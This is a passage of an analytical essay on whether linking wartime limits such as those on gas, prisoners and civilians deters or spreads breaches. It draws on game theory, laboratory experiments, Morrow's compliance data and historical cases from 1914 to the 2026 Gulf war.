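| Weight on next month (*d*) | Limits that hold if separate | Limits that hold if linked |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.57 | none | none |
| 0.57 to 0.74 | B | none |
| 0.74 to 0.83 | B | A and B |
| above 0.83 | A and B | A and B |

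At 0.7, for example, Red would gain 4 by breaking B alone but lose 7, so it would keep B. Under the link, it would gain 14 by breaking both limits and lose about 11.7, so it would break both. Montez and colleagues point out that a casual reader of the earlier theory could miss this danger.

Blue cannot observe *d* directly, and *d* probably changes during a war. A government that expects to surrender within weeks has little reason to care what Blue will do next month. A link that protected both limits in the first year of the war could therefore lead to both being broken in the last, when separate limits would have preserved at least B.

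### What accidents do to linked limits

The breaches discussed so far have all been deliberate, but guards also kill prisoners against orders, and pilots mistake hospital ships for transports. Suppose each of five limits has a 2% monthly chance of an accidental breach, or of an innocent event that the other side mistakes for one, and that a fallen limit is never restored.

If the limits are separate, each lasts 50 months on average. If any breach ends them all, the set has a 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, chance of surviving a given month and lasts 10.4 months on average.

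| After one year | Separate | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of limits standing | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Chance that all five stand | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that none stands | under 0.1% | 70% |

The chance of a year without any accident is the same in both columns. In the other years, three or four limits usually survive if they are separate, and none survive if they are linked. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives a smaller example, in which each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad shock that firms might mistake for cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation survives in exactly one market with a probability of six in sixteen. If they link the markets, that never happens.

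The figures for the five limits assume that accidents on different limits are independent. If one badly disciplined army causes most of them, they will come in clusters, and linking will do less harm. But the figures also assume equal accident rates, and Morrow's data suggest that real rates differ widely. Suppose the limit on killing prisoners has an 8% monthly chance of an accident and the other four, including the limit on gas, have 0.5% each. The limit on gas would last 200 months on average on its own, but only about ten in a fully linked set. Thomas and Willig (2006) reach a similar conclusion about markets in *The risk of contagion from multimarket contact*. As Montez and colleagues summarise it, players may do better to avoid linking games when they can observe actions in one of them only very imperfectly. An AI planner that made all of Blue's limits depend on a single record of whether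 Red obeys the rules would expose every limit to errors on the least reliable one.

Accidents also weaken deterrence, because Red has less reason to protect an arrangement that will probably collapse anyway. For limits A and B with *d* at 0.8, a 2% monthly accident rate for each limit reduces the loss Red expects from ending the linked arrangement from 20 to about 16.6, which is still more than the gain of 14. At a rate of 5%, the loss is about 13, so Red does better to break both limits immediately. Limit B would still hold on its own at that rate, because Red would lose 9.5 by breaking it and gain only 4.

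### How two release tables combine

Blue writes its release table without knowing exactly what is in Red's. Suppose there are five numbered limits and both sides answer every breach in kind. Under Blue's table, a breach of limit 1 also releases limit 2, and a breach of limit 3 also releases limit 4. Under Red's table, a breach of limit 2 also releases limit 3, and a breach of limit 4 also releases limit 5. Then Red breaks limit 1.

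| Step | Side that acts | Limits it breaks | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1 | none of Blue's doing |
| 2 | Blue | 1 and 2 | matches 1, and links 1 to 2 |
| 3 | Red | 2 and 3 | matches 2, and links 2 to 3 |
| 4 | Blue | 3 and 4 | matches 3, and links 3 to 4 |
| 5 | Red | 4 and 5 | matches 4, and links 4 to 5 |
| 6 | Blue | 5 | matches 5 |

All five limits are gone, although neither side linked more than two pairs. If Red had only answered in kind, Blue's links would have led to the loss of limits 1 and 2. If Blue had only answered in kind, only limit 1 would have been lost, because Red's table releases no other limit when limit 1 is broken. Blue therefore cannot tell from its own table alone how dangerous that table is.

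This cascade assumes that each side uses every release it has and treats the other's reply as a fresh breach. Governments often hold back. If each side uses each of its links half the time, the chance that limit 5 falls is one in sixteen, compared with about two in three if they use them nine times in ten. A cascade also needs replies to continue, so if Blue's table listed no releases, Red would get no further than limit 1, though Blue would have given up the threat of retaliation.

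If Red could see both tables, it would know that breaking limit 1 would end Blue's restraint on all five, which might stop it. But a link deters Red only if Red knows about it and believes it, whereas it can spread a breach even if Red has never heard of it. Blue therefore has a strong reason to publish any link it means to use, because a link that its leaders keep secret, or improvise after a breach, cannot prevent that breach.

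### What people do in two games at once

Computer simulations generally favour linking. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, simulated players who met in two games and gradually copied the strategies that earned the most. When players had to treat the games separately, they cooperated 74.1% of the time in the more valuable game and 37.5% in the other. When they could link the games, the rates rose to 87.2% and 64.4%. The successful players usually cut back cooperation in both games after a partner cheated in either. However, they found these strategies through very long trial and error, which no government at war can go through.

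Montez and colleagues tested linking on 436 students in Lausanne, Switzerland, who played two games side by side for money. In each round of each game, a student chose whether to cooperate or defect (act selfishly at the partner's expense). Two cooperators earned 135 points each and two defectors 60 each. A student who defected against a cooperator earned 216 points in the "hard" game and 144 in the "easy" one, and the partner earned 45 in either game. In the earlier notation, *v* was 75 in both games, while *g* was 81 in the hard game and 9 in the easy one.

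Every match lasted at least three rounds. After each round from the third on, a computer continued the match with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the group. This probability serves as *d*. At 0.5, the factor *d*/(1 − *d*) is 1, so theory predicts that if players treat the games separately, cooperation can hold in the easy game (9 against 75) but not in the hard one (81 against 75). If they link the games, it can hold in both (90 against 150). Some students played both games with the same partner and could take full advantage of linking. The rest had a different partner in each game, so they had little reason to link them.

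Having a single partner did not raise average cooperation at any of the three probabilities, but it did change how students reacted to a defection. The researchers looked at students who had just cooperated in both games and met a defection in exactly one. At a probability of 0.5, 25% of those with a single partner then defected in both games, compared with 15% of those with two partners. Students with a single partner were also more likely to cooperate in both games again (30% against 17%), and less likely to defect in only one.

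A second experiment, with 128 students and the probability set at 0.5, should have made linking more powerful because students could punish a defection within the same round. They played the hard game first and saw the result before choosing in the easy game. The shares of rounds that ended in mutual cooperation were as follows:

| Mutual cooperation in | Games together, one partner | Games together, two partners | Hard game first, one partner | Hard game first, two partners |
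|---|---|---|---|---|
| both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| the hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| the easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

In both experiments, students with one partner reached full cooperation more often than students with two, but they also lost cooperation in both games more often. Playing the hard game first helped single partners cooperate in it, but overall cooperation was again no higher than with two partners. Montez and colleagues call linking a "double-edged sword", and they find it puzzling that players did not stop linking when it hurt them.

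A partner's defection in one game affected cooperation in the other much more when students played both games with the same partner. In the *Online Appendix to “Multigame Contact”*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues examined students who had cooperated in both games and whose partner had cooperated in the hard one. With a single partner, 94% cooperated again in the hard game if the partner had also cooperated in the easy game, but only 49% did if the partner had defected there. With separate partners, the figures were 82% and 74%.

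British students cooperated less when they played two games at once. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) had 316 students play for at least 20 rounds, in which they could give up 2 points so that a partner gained either 4 (the high game) or 3 (the low game). Students who played only the high game cooperated in it 78.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for those who also played the low game with the same partner. This is weak evidence against linking, because the rate was also lower, at 62.4%, among students who played the two games with different partners and hardly linked them. The gaps also appeared in the first round, before anyone had a breach to punish. Playing two games at once may itself make people less cooperative.

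The result most relevant to war may be that people link inconsistently. Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, paired a game that rewards cheating with one in which both players do best by cooperating as long as each expects the other to. The second game resembles a limit that neither side would gain by breaking first. Playing both games with the same partner could reduce cooperation in each, and it lowered earnings. Many students punished a defection only in the game where it occurred, and this was too weak to prevent defections. Others occasionally punished across games, which disrupted cooperation in the second game, where it should have been safe. If Blue links its limits only occasionally, it may likewise deter few breaches and lose limits that would otherwise have held.

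The behavior of students playing for a few francs is weak evidence of how governments that have lost soldiers would act. The students also saw every move accurately and could not explain their own. In a war, misread events would probably make linking do more harm than it did in the laboratory, though clear public warnings could make it work better.

### Limiting how long a release lasts

The harm from linking depends heavily on the assumption that a lost limit never returns. Blue could instead drop its limits for a fixed number of months, *T*, and then restore them. Red's breach then costs it *v* for only *T* months, and the condition becomes

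*g* ≤ *v* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ).

With *d* at 0.8, a two-month release is enough to protect limit B alone, since Red would lose 4.3 to gain 4. Protecting both A and B through a link takes a six-month release. Thomas's analysis of firms also supports punishing only as much as is needed to prevent cheating, because price wars will break out even when nobody has cheated.

With a 2% monthly accident rate on each limit, the linked release has to last eight months to deter Red. The two limits would then be in force about 76% of the time. Under a permanent release, both would be gone after 25 months on average. If Blue kept the limits separate and used two-month releases, B would be in force 96% of the time and A never. When the limits are weighted by their monthly values, the linked arrangement is worth 3.8 to Red and the separate one 2.9. Linking is therefore better in this example, provided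 both sides restore their limits on schedule.

A fixed term also lets both sides stop without conceding anything. If the release instead lasts until the enemy complies, Blue may wait for Red to stop while Red treats Blue's reply as a reason to continue, and neither will stop first. But the law of reprisals requires Blue to stop as soon as Red complies, so Blue could lawfully use the term only as a maximum, and stopping early may leave Red with a net gain from its breach. A time limit also cannot undo any killing done during the release.

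### Asking for more evidence before responding

Blue could also wait to respond until the same limit appears to be broken in two consecutive months. With a 2% chance of an independent accident each month, a false alarm on a given limit would occur about once in 200 years. However, Red could breach a limit for two months before Blue responds. The delayed response would still deter Red from breaking limit B, because Red would gain 7.2 and lose 9.6, but it would not deter Red from breaking limits A and B when they are linked, because Red would gain 25.2 and lose 16. If Red knows the rule, it can also break a limit every other month without provoking Blue.

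A more promising approach is to compare apparent breaches across limits. Accidents usually affect one limit at a time, while a government that has decided to ignore the rules is likely to break several. Blue could answer a single breach in kind and release other limits only if Red appears to break at least two in the same month. If each of five limits has an independent 2% chance of an accidental breach each month, accidents alone would meet this condition about once in 22 years.

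Several economic models support combining evidence in this way. Matsushima (*Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion*, 1998) showed that firms that cannot observe each other perfectly can still cooperate almost fully if they meet in enough markets. Kobayashi and Ohta (*Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, 2012) found that under the best symmetric arrangement in their model, the total loss from imperfect information across all markets is no larger than the loss in the most tempting market alone.

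Their model assumes that both firms see the same signals. Enemies in war rarely do. Red may know that a camp commander disobeyed orders, while Blue sees only the bodies. *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) covers players who each see only their own error-prone signals. It still finds a linked strategy that does better per market than treating each market separately, as long as there are enough markets. A player who follows it divides the markets into two groups and punishes by ending cooperation only in the second. Punishment becomes much more likely when every market in the first group looks bad at once.

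Linking of this kind is very different from dropping every limit after any breach. Thomas describes a weakness in it. If false alarms are very rare, a firm can cheat in one market, count on the other market to look normal, and blame its rival's poor results on bad luck. Red could similarly kill prisoners month after month, insist that the guards were acting on their own, and spare Blue's hospital ships.

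### Finding a way back

A side that has dropped a limit also needs a way to resume it. In Iwasaki and colleagues' strategy, a punishing player returns to full cooperation with some probability after signs that the other is cooperating. Donahue and colleagues calculated how forgiving a player can be without inviting exploitation. If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, a player who treats each game separately can forgive up to two-thirds of defections and still leave a patient partner no reason to cheat. A player who links two games can forgive more in one by being stricter in the other.

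Forgiveness can also keep a breach from spreading. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, simulated 24 players who cooperated conditionally and one who always defected. The players sometimes carried their reaction to one partner over to another. When they answered every defection with their own, the defector eventually destroyed cooperation throughout the group. When they forgave a third of defections, the damage stayed near the defector. Too much forgiveness let the defector profit, so the best level depended on how often reactions carried over. In this model, defection spreads between partners rather than between limits, but a side that sometimes forgives a breach would break a chain of releases in the same way.

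Full linkage makes recovery harder because it gives Red no reward for improving one thing at a time. If Red stops killing prisoners but continues to use gas, and Blue insists on full compliance, Blue restores none of its own limits. The results of Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people behave somewhat like this. Students cooperated in the low game about 45% of the time when their partner cooperated in that game but defected in the high game, compared with about 72% when the defection in the high game came from someone else.

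## Whether breaches have spread from one limit to another in real wars

Some students in the Lausanne experiments answered a defection in one game by defecting in the other. If governments at war do the same, a side whose captured soldiers are treated unusually badly should tend to respond with unusually serious breaches of other rules, such as those protecting enemy civilians. Morrow looked for this pattern in wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 and found little sign of it. However, a few individual wars contain good examples of one breach leading to another of a different kind.

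### How Morrow tested for firewalls

Each case in Morrow's data covers one state's conduct toward one enemy on one issue over a whole war. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. Morrow, Hyeran Jo and a team of assistants read histories and press reports, then scored how serious the violations were and how often they happened. The two scores together place each case at one of four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases in the IILJ draft that the team scored from evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

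The firewall test uses eight issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct on the high seas, prisoners, and the wounded. Morrow left out the ninth, declarations of war, because a state can break that rule only at the start of a war and its enemy cannot reply in kind.

Enemies tend to behave alike on a given issue. The two sides are at the same level of compliance in 580 of 1,066 cases, and more than one level apart in only 76. Morrow estimates that once one side has broken the rules on an issue, there is an almost five in six chance that the other will break them within five days.

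These replies in kind make a simple comparison across issues misleading. Suppose Red's army abuses both prisoners and civilians, and Blue answers each abuse in kind. Red's abuse of prisoners will then occur alongside Blue's abuse of civilians, although neither side answered the abuse of one group by abusing the other.

Morrow therefore compared *residuals*, the gaps between how a side behaved on an issue and how a statistical model predicted it would behave. The model already accounts for the enemy's conduct on the same issue and for other influences such as treaty ratification, relative power and the intensity of the war. If Blue treats civilians worse than predicted in the wars where Red treats prisoners worse than predicted, retaliation in kind is no longer a good explanation, and retaliation across issues becomes a plausible one.

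The eight issues form 28 pairs. Between enemies, five of the 28 correlations were statistically significant at the 0.1 level, which unrelated issues would reach by chance one time in ten, so chance alone would produce about three. Two of the five were negative, including the largest, between cultural property and the high seas. When one side behaved unusually badly on one of those issues, its enemy tended to behave unusually well on the other, which is the opposite of retaliation. The other three were positive. If the 28 tests were independent, chance would produce three or more significant positive correlations about one time in six. Morrow calls the result weak evidence for firewalls, which seems fair.

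### Why one side's breaches come together

The correlations are much stronger when both issues concern the same side's conduct. Fifteen of the 28 were positive and significant, nine of them at the stricter 0.001 level, and none was significantly negative. A state that behaved worse than predicted on one issue usually did so on others.

The issues fall into two clusters. The first covers aerial bombing, chemical and biological weapons, and conduct on the high seas, which senior officers or governments mostly control. The second covers the treatment of civilians, prisoners and the wounded, whom any armed soldier can harm. Morrow suggests that a government that has openly broken one rule in the first cluster may see little reason to keep the others. The rules in the second cluster tend to fail together when an army lacks discipline.

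Neither explanation depends on what the enemy did. If Red's breach releases Blue from an unrelated limit, Blue would have kept that limit had Red kept its own, but a government that generally disregards limits will break several of them whatever its enemy does. In either case, an outside observer can see several limits broken in quick succession.

In some cases, the dates of first violations clearly point to general disregard for the rules. Bulgaria first broke the rules on Serbian prisoners and on Serbian wounded on the same day, 30 June 1913, as the Second Balkan War began. Germany first broke the rules on Soviet prisoners on 22 June 1941, the day it invaded, and the rules on bombing two days later. The Soviet Union had hardly had time to do anything that Germany could claim to be retaliating for.

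A state can also disregard the rules against one enemy while largely keeping them with another. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, using figures from Morrow's book, reports that about 4% of Western prisoners in German camps died, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany's treatment of captured British soldiers would therefore have been a very poor guide to its respect for the rules on the Eastern Front.

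Governments can also drop several limits at once because the war itself changes. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) describes a government that orders violations when the stakes of the next battle, meaning the difference between winning and losing it for the government's prospects in the war, exceed a threshold. That threshold is the cost of the violations divided by how much they raise the chance of winning the battle. The model has only one kind of violation, but the reasoning extends to several. Suppose a government observes three limits with thresholds of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. If the stakes rise from 0.1 to 0.3, it has a reason to drop all three, although no breach has released any of them.

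### What the test could have missed

Because each score covers a whole war, the firewall test cannot show who acted first. Dates would help, but one breach following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. In the Iran-Iraq War, Iran's first recorded violation against Iraqi prisoners dates from March 1983, and Iraq's first major use of gas dates from that October. But the Iranians were gaining ground when Iraq used the gas, so Iraq had a military reason that had nothing to do with prisoners.

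The data do not cover some possible links. Morrow left out the law of neutrality because it does not concern how enemies treat each other, so the test cannot show whether breaches spread to a limit like Blue's at the neighbour's border. The data also omit declarations of war. On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor without declaring war, and within hours the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning. This looks like one breach releasing another, although American planners had discussed such a campaign before the attack.

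There is also little evidence on some issues. Morrow could compare both sides' conduct for 102 pairs of enemies on chemical and biological weapons, but for only 33 on cultural property. Where the team knew nothing about one side's conduct, it often entered a standard score that assumed a few violations, which would tend to hide a real connection between issues.

Scores from the Korean and Vietnam wars are consistent with the weaker side retaliating for one kind of breach with another. The American-led forces scored badly on bombing and well on the treatment of enemy wounded, while the reverse was true of their enemies, who had few aircraft. North Korea and North Vietnam may have taken revenge for the bombing on the enemies they could reach. But the scores would look the same if their soldiers had mistreated the wounded from the start for other reasons.

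Morrow's 2014 book may put the result differently from the draft. Its index lists a "lack of statistical evidence for" firewalls, but the entry for "cross-issue retaliation" refers to the same place, so the phrase could mean a lack of evidence for either. In the chapter summary, the question is whether firewalls exist "so that violations by one side on one issue are not correlated" with the other side's violations on different issues. By that definition, finding few correlations supports the existence of firewalls, which is the draft's interpretation. The support is weak, though, because a test with so many gaps could easily miss a connection.

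Chilton objects that even readers trained in statistics will struggle to follow how Morrow tests each hypothesis, and that the data cover only wars between states, which have become less common than civil wars. In Morrow's theory, an enemy can also learn something about a state's intentions from its ratification of a treaty, but it can learn much less now that almost every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions.

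### From mines to food in the First World War

The naval war of 1914 and 1915 is probably the best-known case of each side citing the last breach to justify a new kind.

| Date | Measure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| November 1914 | Britain declares the whole North Sea a military area, which neutral ships enter at their own risk | Germany has scattered mines in open waters |
| February 1915 | Germany declares a war zone around Britain and Ireland, where it will sink enemy merchant ships even if it cannot save the people aboard | Britain is stopping neutral trade with Germany, including food |
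| March 1915 | Britain and France set out to stop all goods from reaching or leaving Germany | Germany's submarine campaign |

The measures affected different people. The British zone restricted neutral ships, the submarines threatened crews and passengers, and the blockade cut off supplies to German civilians. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people. Morrow's data, however, group mines, submarines and the blockade under conduct on the high seas, so a cascade from one maritime rule to another would not appear in the firewall test.

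The sequence was also less tidy than the stated reasons suggest. Britain had been tightening its controls on trade since August 1914, before Germany declared its submarine zone, and German naval officers wanted a submarine campaign because they thought it could win the war. The starting point is also debatable. The IILJ draft treats France's seizure of German merchant ships in August 1914 as the first violation at sea between those two countries. Within a month, Germany lost almost two-thirds of its merchant shipping to seizures and to internment in neutral ports. If the table began with the French seizures, Germany's minelaying could look like a response.

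Some changes in submarine warfare had practical causes. A submarine had to surface to warn a merchant ship, and it had no room for the ship's crew. Britain then sent out Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as merchantmen, which made surfacing even more dangerous. German captains who attacked without warning after that may have been protecting themselves rather than retaliating for the blockade.

Other disputes stayed on one issue. France interned 45,000 German and Austrian civilians when the war began because it feared spies and saboteurs. Germany interned French civilians in return, but only after the German public had learned of the French policy.

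German attacks on hospital ships led to a clearer case of spread. British and French aircraft bombed the city of Freiburg in April 1917, and Britain announced the raid as a reprisal for those attacks. Both sides were already bombing cities, so the raid did not break a new limit, but Britain publicly used attacks on the wounded at sea to justify an attack on civilians on land. France also responded by endangering prisoners, putting captured German officers aboard its own hospital ships to deter attacks. The dispute eased when Spain supplied naval officers to sail on the ships as neutral observers. Germany's ally Austria-Hungary did not attack hospital ships, as Morrow records.

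### Bombing and captured airmen

Air raids seem to repeatedly put an unrelated limit at risk, the protection of captured aircrew. A country that cannot bomb its enemy in return may still be able to retaliate against the airmen it has captured.

Japan wrote this connection into law. In April 1942 American bombers led by James Doolittle raided Tokyo and other cities, and Japan captured eight of the airmen. It passed the Enemy Airmen Act that August, applied it retroactively to try the eight, and executed three of them in October. The act was also the supposed legal basis for killing captured airmen at Fukuoka in 1945. An American military commission convicted Colonel Yoshinao Sato and 24 other officers of murdering those airmen and other prisoners, and sentenced nine of the officers to death. General Douglas MacArthur commuted the sentences in 1950.

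The raids were less clearly breaches than the killings were. No treaty specifically regulated bombing from the air, and Japan had bombed Chinese cities. The Act singled out airmen for execution, but it cannot explain Japan's treatment of prisoners in general, because Japanese forces were abusing captured soldiers before any American aircraft reached Tokyo. The two sides did not abandon other limits together. Japan mostly refrained from using its submarines against Allied merchant shipping, although the United States was using its own submarines that way against Japan. The United States did not use gas.

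In Germany, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, encouraged civilians to lynch airmen who had parachuted from their aircraft, and crowds killed a number of them. In 1966 North Vietnam threatened to try captured American pilots as war criminals but did not hold the trials. These cases don't establish a general law, but they suggest that when breaches spread, they may spread to whatever targets the injured side can reach.

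### Why gas stayed out of the war in Europe

When the Second World War began, Britain, France and Germany publicly promised not to bomb civilians or use gas, and Germany announced that it would follow the rules on stopping and searching merchant ships. A German submarine broke those rules on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, when it sank the British liner *Athenia*. Hitler denied that Germany was responsible, and he later approved unrestricted submarine warfare. Both sides abandoned the limit on bombing cities in stages, and by 1945 neither was observing much of it. But the armies in Europe had largely kept the limit on gas, apart from a few German uses against Soviet forces.

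In July 1944, after the V-weapon attacks had begun, Churchill asked the British military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany. He wanted to use gas only if Britain's survival depended on it or if it would shorten the war by a year. The chiefs advised against it because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to use it in return. Churchill was not persuaded but let the matter drop, and the limit on gas held.

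Hitler also refused to use gas. Germany did not use it even against the Normandy landings, though it had developed nerve gases that the Allies lacked. Both sides kept stocks ready, which created the risk of an accidental release. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying mustard gas. The gas killed Allied servicemen and Italian civilians, but neither side treated the accident as the start of a gas war.

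These events fit Morrow's theory, but they also fit explanations that need no firewalls. Jeffrey Legro argues that military culture, meaning the way an armed force prepares to fight, predicts whether a state will restrain its use of bombers, submarines and gas. Richard Price argues that a taboo against chemical weapons grew out of the fear of poisoning. Morrow accepts part of Legro's account but thinks that law shaped military culture. If Legro or Price is right, the limit on gas held for reasons particular to gas, and the enemies need not have shared an understanding that retaliation should stay within the issue where a limit was broken.

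A dispute over prisoners is better evidence that the two sides could keep one issue separate from others. In October 1942, after learning that British raiders had tied the hands of captured Germans, Germany shackled more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return. Britain stopped that December, and Germany stopped the following year. Bombers were attacking cities throughout this period, but Churchill and Hitler, who were both involved in the dispute, did not let it go beyond shackling.

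### Hitler's idea of renouncing the Geneva Convention

In February 1945, within days of the Allied bombing of Dresden, Hitler considered renouncing the Geneva Convention on prisoners. According to records that prosecutors later used at Nuremberg, he reasoned that the Western powers were killing defenceless people in German cities, so Germany should show that it too would fight by every means. He also hoped that renouncing the convention would make Germans resist harder.

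This plan would have answered bombing by removing protection from prisoners. It went much further than Japan had, because it covered every captured soldier. Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations at the armed forces' high command, and Karl Dönitz, the head of the navy, both advised against it. Jodl feared that Germany would again take the blame before the world, as it had by declaring war in 1914. Dönitz thought it better to take any measures that seemed necessary without announcing them. Neither argued that the prisoners had done nothing to lose their protection.

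Germany never renounced the Convention, and most of its Western prisoners survived the war, although conditions worsened in the last months and guards forced many of them on long marches. The German government had still come close to linking the two limits. Dönitz's advice also shows that a government can break a treaty without renouncing it, so the lack of a renunciation doesn't prove that the government complied.

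### The Gulf war of 2026

Evidence about wars still in recent memory is much weaker. Morrow preferred histories written decades after the events and gave unsupported press allegations the lowest quality score. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026, and few claims about who first broke which rule in it would score well by that standard.

The clearest attempt in this war to link unrelated limits was President Trump's threat to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz. Closing a strait to merchant ships and bombing power plants break different rules and hurt different people. The threat shows that a president was willing to link the two in public, but it doesn't show that the United States dropped a limit. Data like Morrow's would not include the threat, because they cover only what the two sides did.

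Reports of strikes on power and water installations raise several questions at once, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A particular side hit the plant | weapon fragments, tracking data or an admission |
| The strike broke the law | evidence of how the plant was used, what harm the attacker expected, and what the commander knew |
| The strike answered an earlier breach | orders or warnings from before the strike, or a sudden change in targets after the breach |

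Governments tend to offer the third claim most freely, and it is the hardest to check.

Iran has also struck third states in the Gulf. If American forces attack Iran from a base in one of these countries, Iran can argue that the base is a military target and that the host has given up its neutrality. That argument is much weaker for a port or a desalination plant that serves civilians. Violations by the United States also don't permit reprisals against a neutral country.

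The purpose of such strikes can be hard to determine. A strike may be local in military terms and still matter immediately to alliances and markets (Small Wars Journal, 2026). An attack on a Gulf port could be a reply to bombing, a way to make the host expel American forces, or an attempt to raise the price of oil. Only in the first case would one breach have spread to another limit.

### Infrastructure attacks in Russia and Ukraine

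The war between Russia and Ukraine, which entered its fifth year in February 2026, provides a longer record. On 10 October 2022, two days after an explosion damaged the Crimean Bridge, Russia launched missiles at cities and power installations across Ukraine. Putin cited the explosion as a reason, but Russian missiles had already hit a power station in Kharkiv in September, when Ukrainian forces were advancing nearby. The explosion may have affected the timing and scale of the campaign, but it cannot be why Russia first attacked the electricity supply.

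Nobody disputes that the October strikes took place, since Russia announced them, but whether they were legal is a separate question. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over the campaign against the electricity network. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe the accusations, but nobody has yet stood trial. Russia rejects the court's authority.

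Ukraine has attacked Russian oil refineries, which it says supply the army. If a given refinery does, striking it may be lawful regardless of any earlier Russian breach. A lawful strike would not be evidence that Ukraine had dropped a limit, even though it resembles a reply to the attacks on Ukraine's own energy supply.

Russia and Ukraine have also tried to restore one limit while others remained broken. In March 2025, under American pressure, both said they would stop attacking energy infrastructure for 30 days. Each soon accused the other of violations, but they had been able to negotiate over energy alone while other fighting continued. They also kept exchanging prisoners, although United Nations investigators had documented killings of captured soldiers by both armies within the first year of the war.

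## Why people who see one rule broken break others

Indiscipline or a government's contempt for the rules could explain why one side's breaches tend to come together in Morrow's data. Psychologists have also suggested that people who see others disregard one rule care less about following rules in general. If that is right, Blue's soldiers might begin to loot houses after hearing that somebody has shot prisoners, even without an order or a wish to retaliate.

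### How disregard for one rule might weaken the rest

People often copy what others do because they assume that common behavior is probably sensible. Copying explains why people litter where others have littered, but not why they would steal there. In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) proposed a mechanism for how seeing one rule broken could lead people to break others. They distinguish three goals that compete to guide behavior: acting appropriately, feeling good right now, and protecting or increasing one's resources. When someone sees illegal graffiti, he learns that others did not act appropriately, which weakens that goal in him and strengthens the other two. He may then break a different rule, such as by dropping a piece of paper because carrying it is a nuisance, or taking money because he wants it.

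Lindenberg, Six and Keizer (2021), in *Social Contagion and Goal Framing*, add that the goal of acting appropriately is usually the weakest of the three and fades unless people keep seeing signs that others respect the rules. Seeing such signs should therefore strengthen it. The paper cites field experiments in which passers-by were more likely to help pick up dropped groceries after seeing someone sweep the pavement.

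Restraint in war depends heavily on this goal because restraint is rarely pleasant or advantageous at the time. A platoon that takes prisoners instead of shooting them has to guard and feed them.

### Six experiments in Dutch public places

Keizer and colleagues tested the idea by arranging ordinary places so that people could see (or in one case hear) that others had broken a rule. A hidden observer then counted how many people broke a second rule. In the comparison condition, there was no sign that anyone had broken the first rule.

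| Place | Rule others had broken | Rule people could then break | Broke it when others had kept the first rule | Broke it when others had broken the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley with parked bicycles | no graffiti | no littering | 33% | 69% |
| Car park | no bicycles locked to the fence | no entry through a gap in the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Supermarket garage | return shopping carts | no littering | 30% | 58% |
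| Bicycle shed near a station | no fireworks before New Year's Eve | no littering | 52% | 80% |
| Mailbox | no graffiti | no stealing | 13% | 27% |
| Mailbox | no littering | no stealing | 13% | 25% |

In the littering experiments, people found a flyer from an invented sportswear shop on their bicycle or car. At the car park, obeying the sign meant a 200-metre detour. At the mailbox, an envelope with a visible five-euro note hung out of the slot, and the researchers counted taking or opening it as theft.

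People may break other rules because disorder suggests to them that the police are not paying attention. Keizer and colleagues reply that the local police generally tolerate littering but not theft, so a potential thief can infer little from litter about the risk of arrest. This is a good answer about the police, but litter could also suggest that the neighbours don't care about the street, so a thief has less reason to fear that they will step in.

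The results on theft are also weaker than those on littering and trespass. The percentages correspond to 9 thefts among 71 people at the clean mailbox, 16 among 60 at the one with graffiti and 18 among 72 at the one with litter. Both comparisons use the same 71 people as the baseline. For the littered mailbox, Keizer and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but their test statistic gives about 0.06 on a standard two-sided test.

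Other problems affect all six experiments. The researchers had to change the whole place at once, so they could not randomly assign each passer-by to a clean or a dirty street. The hidden observers could presumably tell which condition they were watching, which might have influenced borderline judgements. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker, Dutch methodologists, published a critique of the group's methods and statistics in 2014.

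Later work gives the idea some support. The original group found that graffiti led to more littering when a sign prohibiting graffiti hung beside it, presumably because the sign made the disrespect for the rule more obvious. Outside the group, Gulino and Masera found that supermarket customers stole more after local corruption scandals. So it seems likely that seeing one rule broken can lead people to break others, but the percentages from the Dutch streets are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

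### How far the effect reaches

If seeing one rule broken weakens respect for every rule, it should make people more likely to break even unrelated rules. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) tested this in a Berlin laboratory in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*. Participants saw six dice on a screen and were told to report truthfully the number on the one marked with a cross. They received whatever number they reported in euros, so they could earn more by lying.

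Another 278 people, the observers, each saw what one earlier participant had done, either an honest report or a false one. They then did one of three tasks:

- In the *dice* task, they reported a marked number themselves.
- In the *dots* task, they said which half of a screen held more dots. In 8 of the 12 rounds, the wrong answer paid more.
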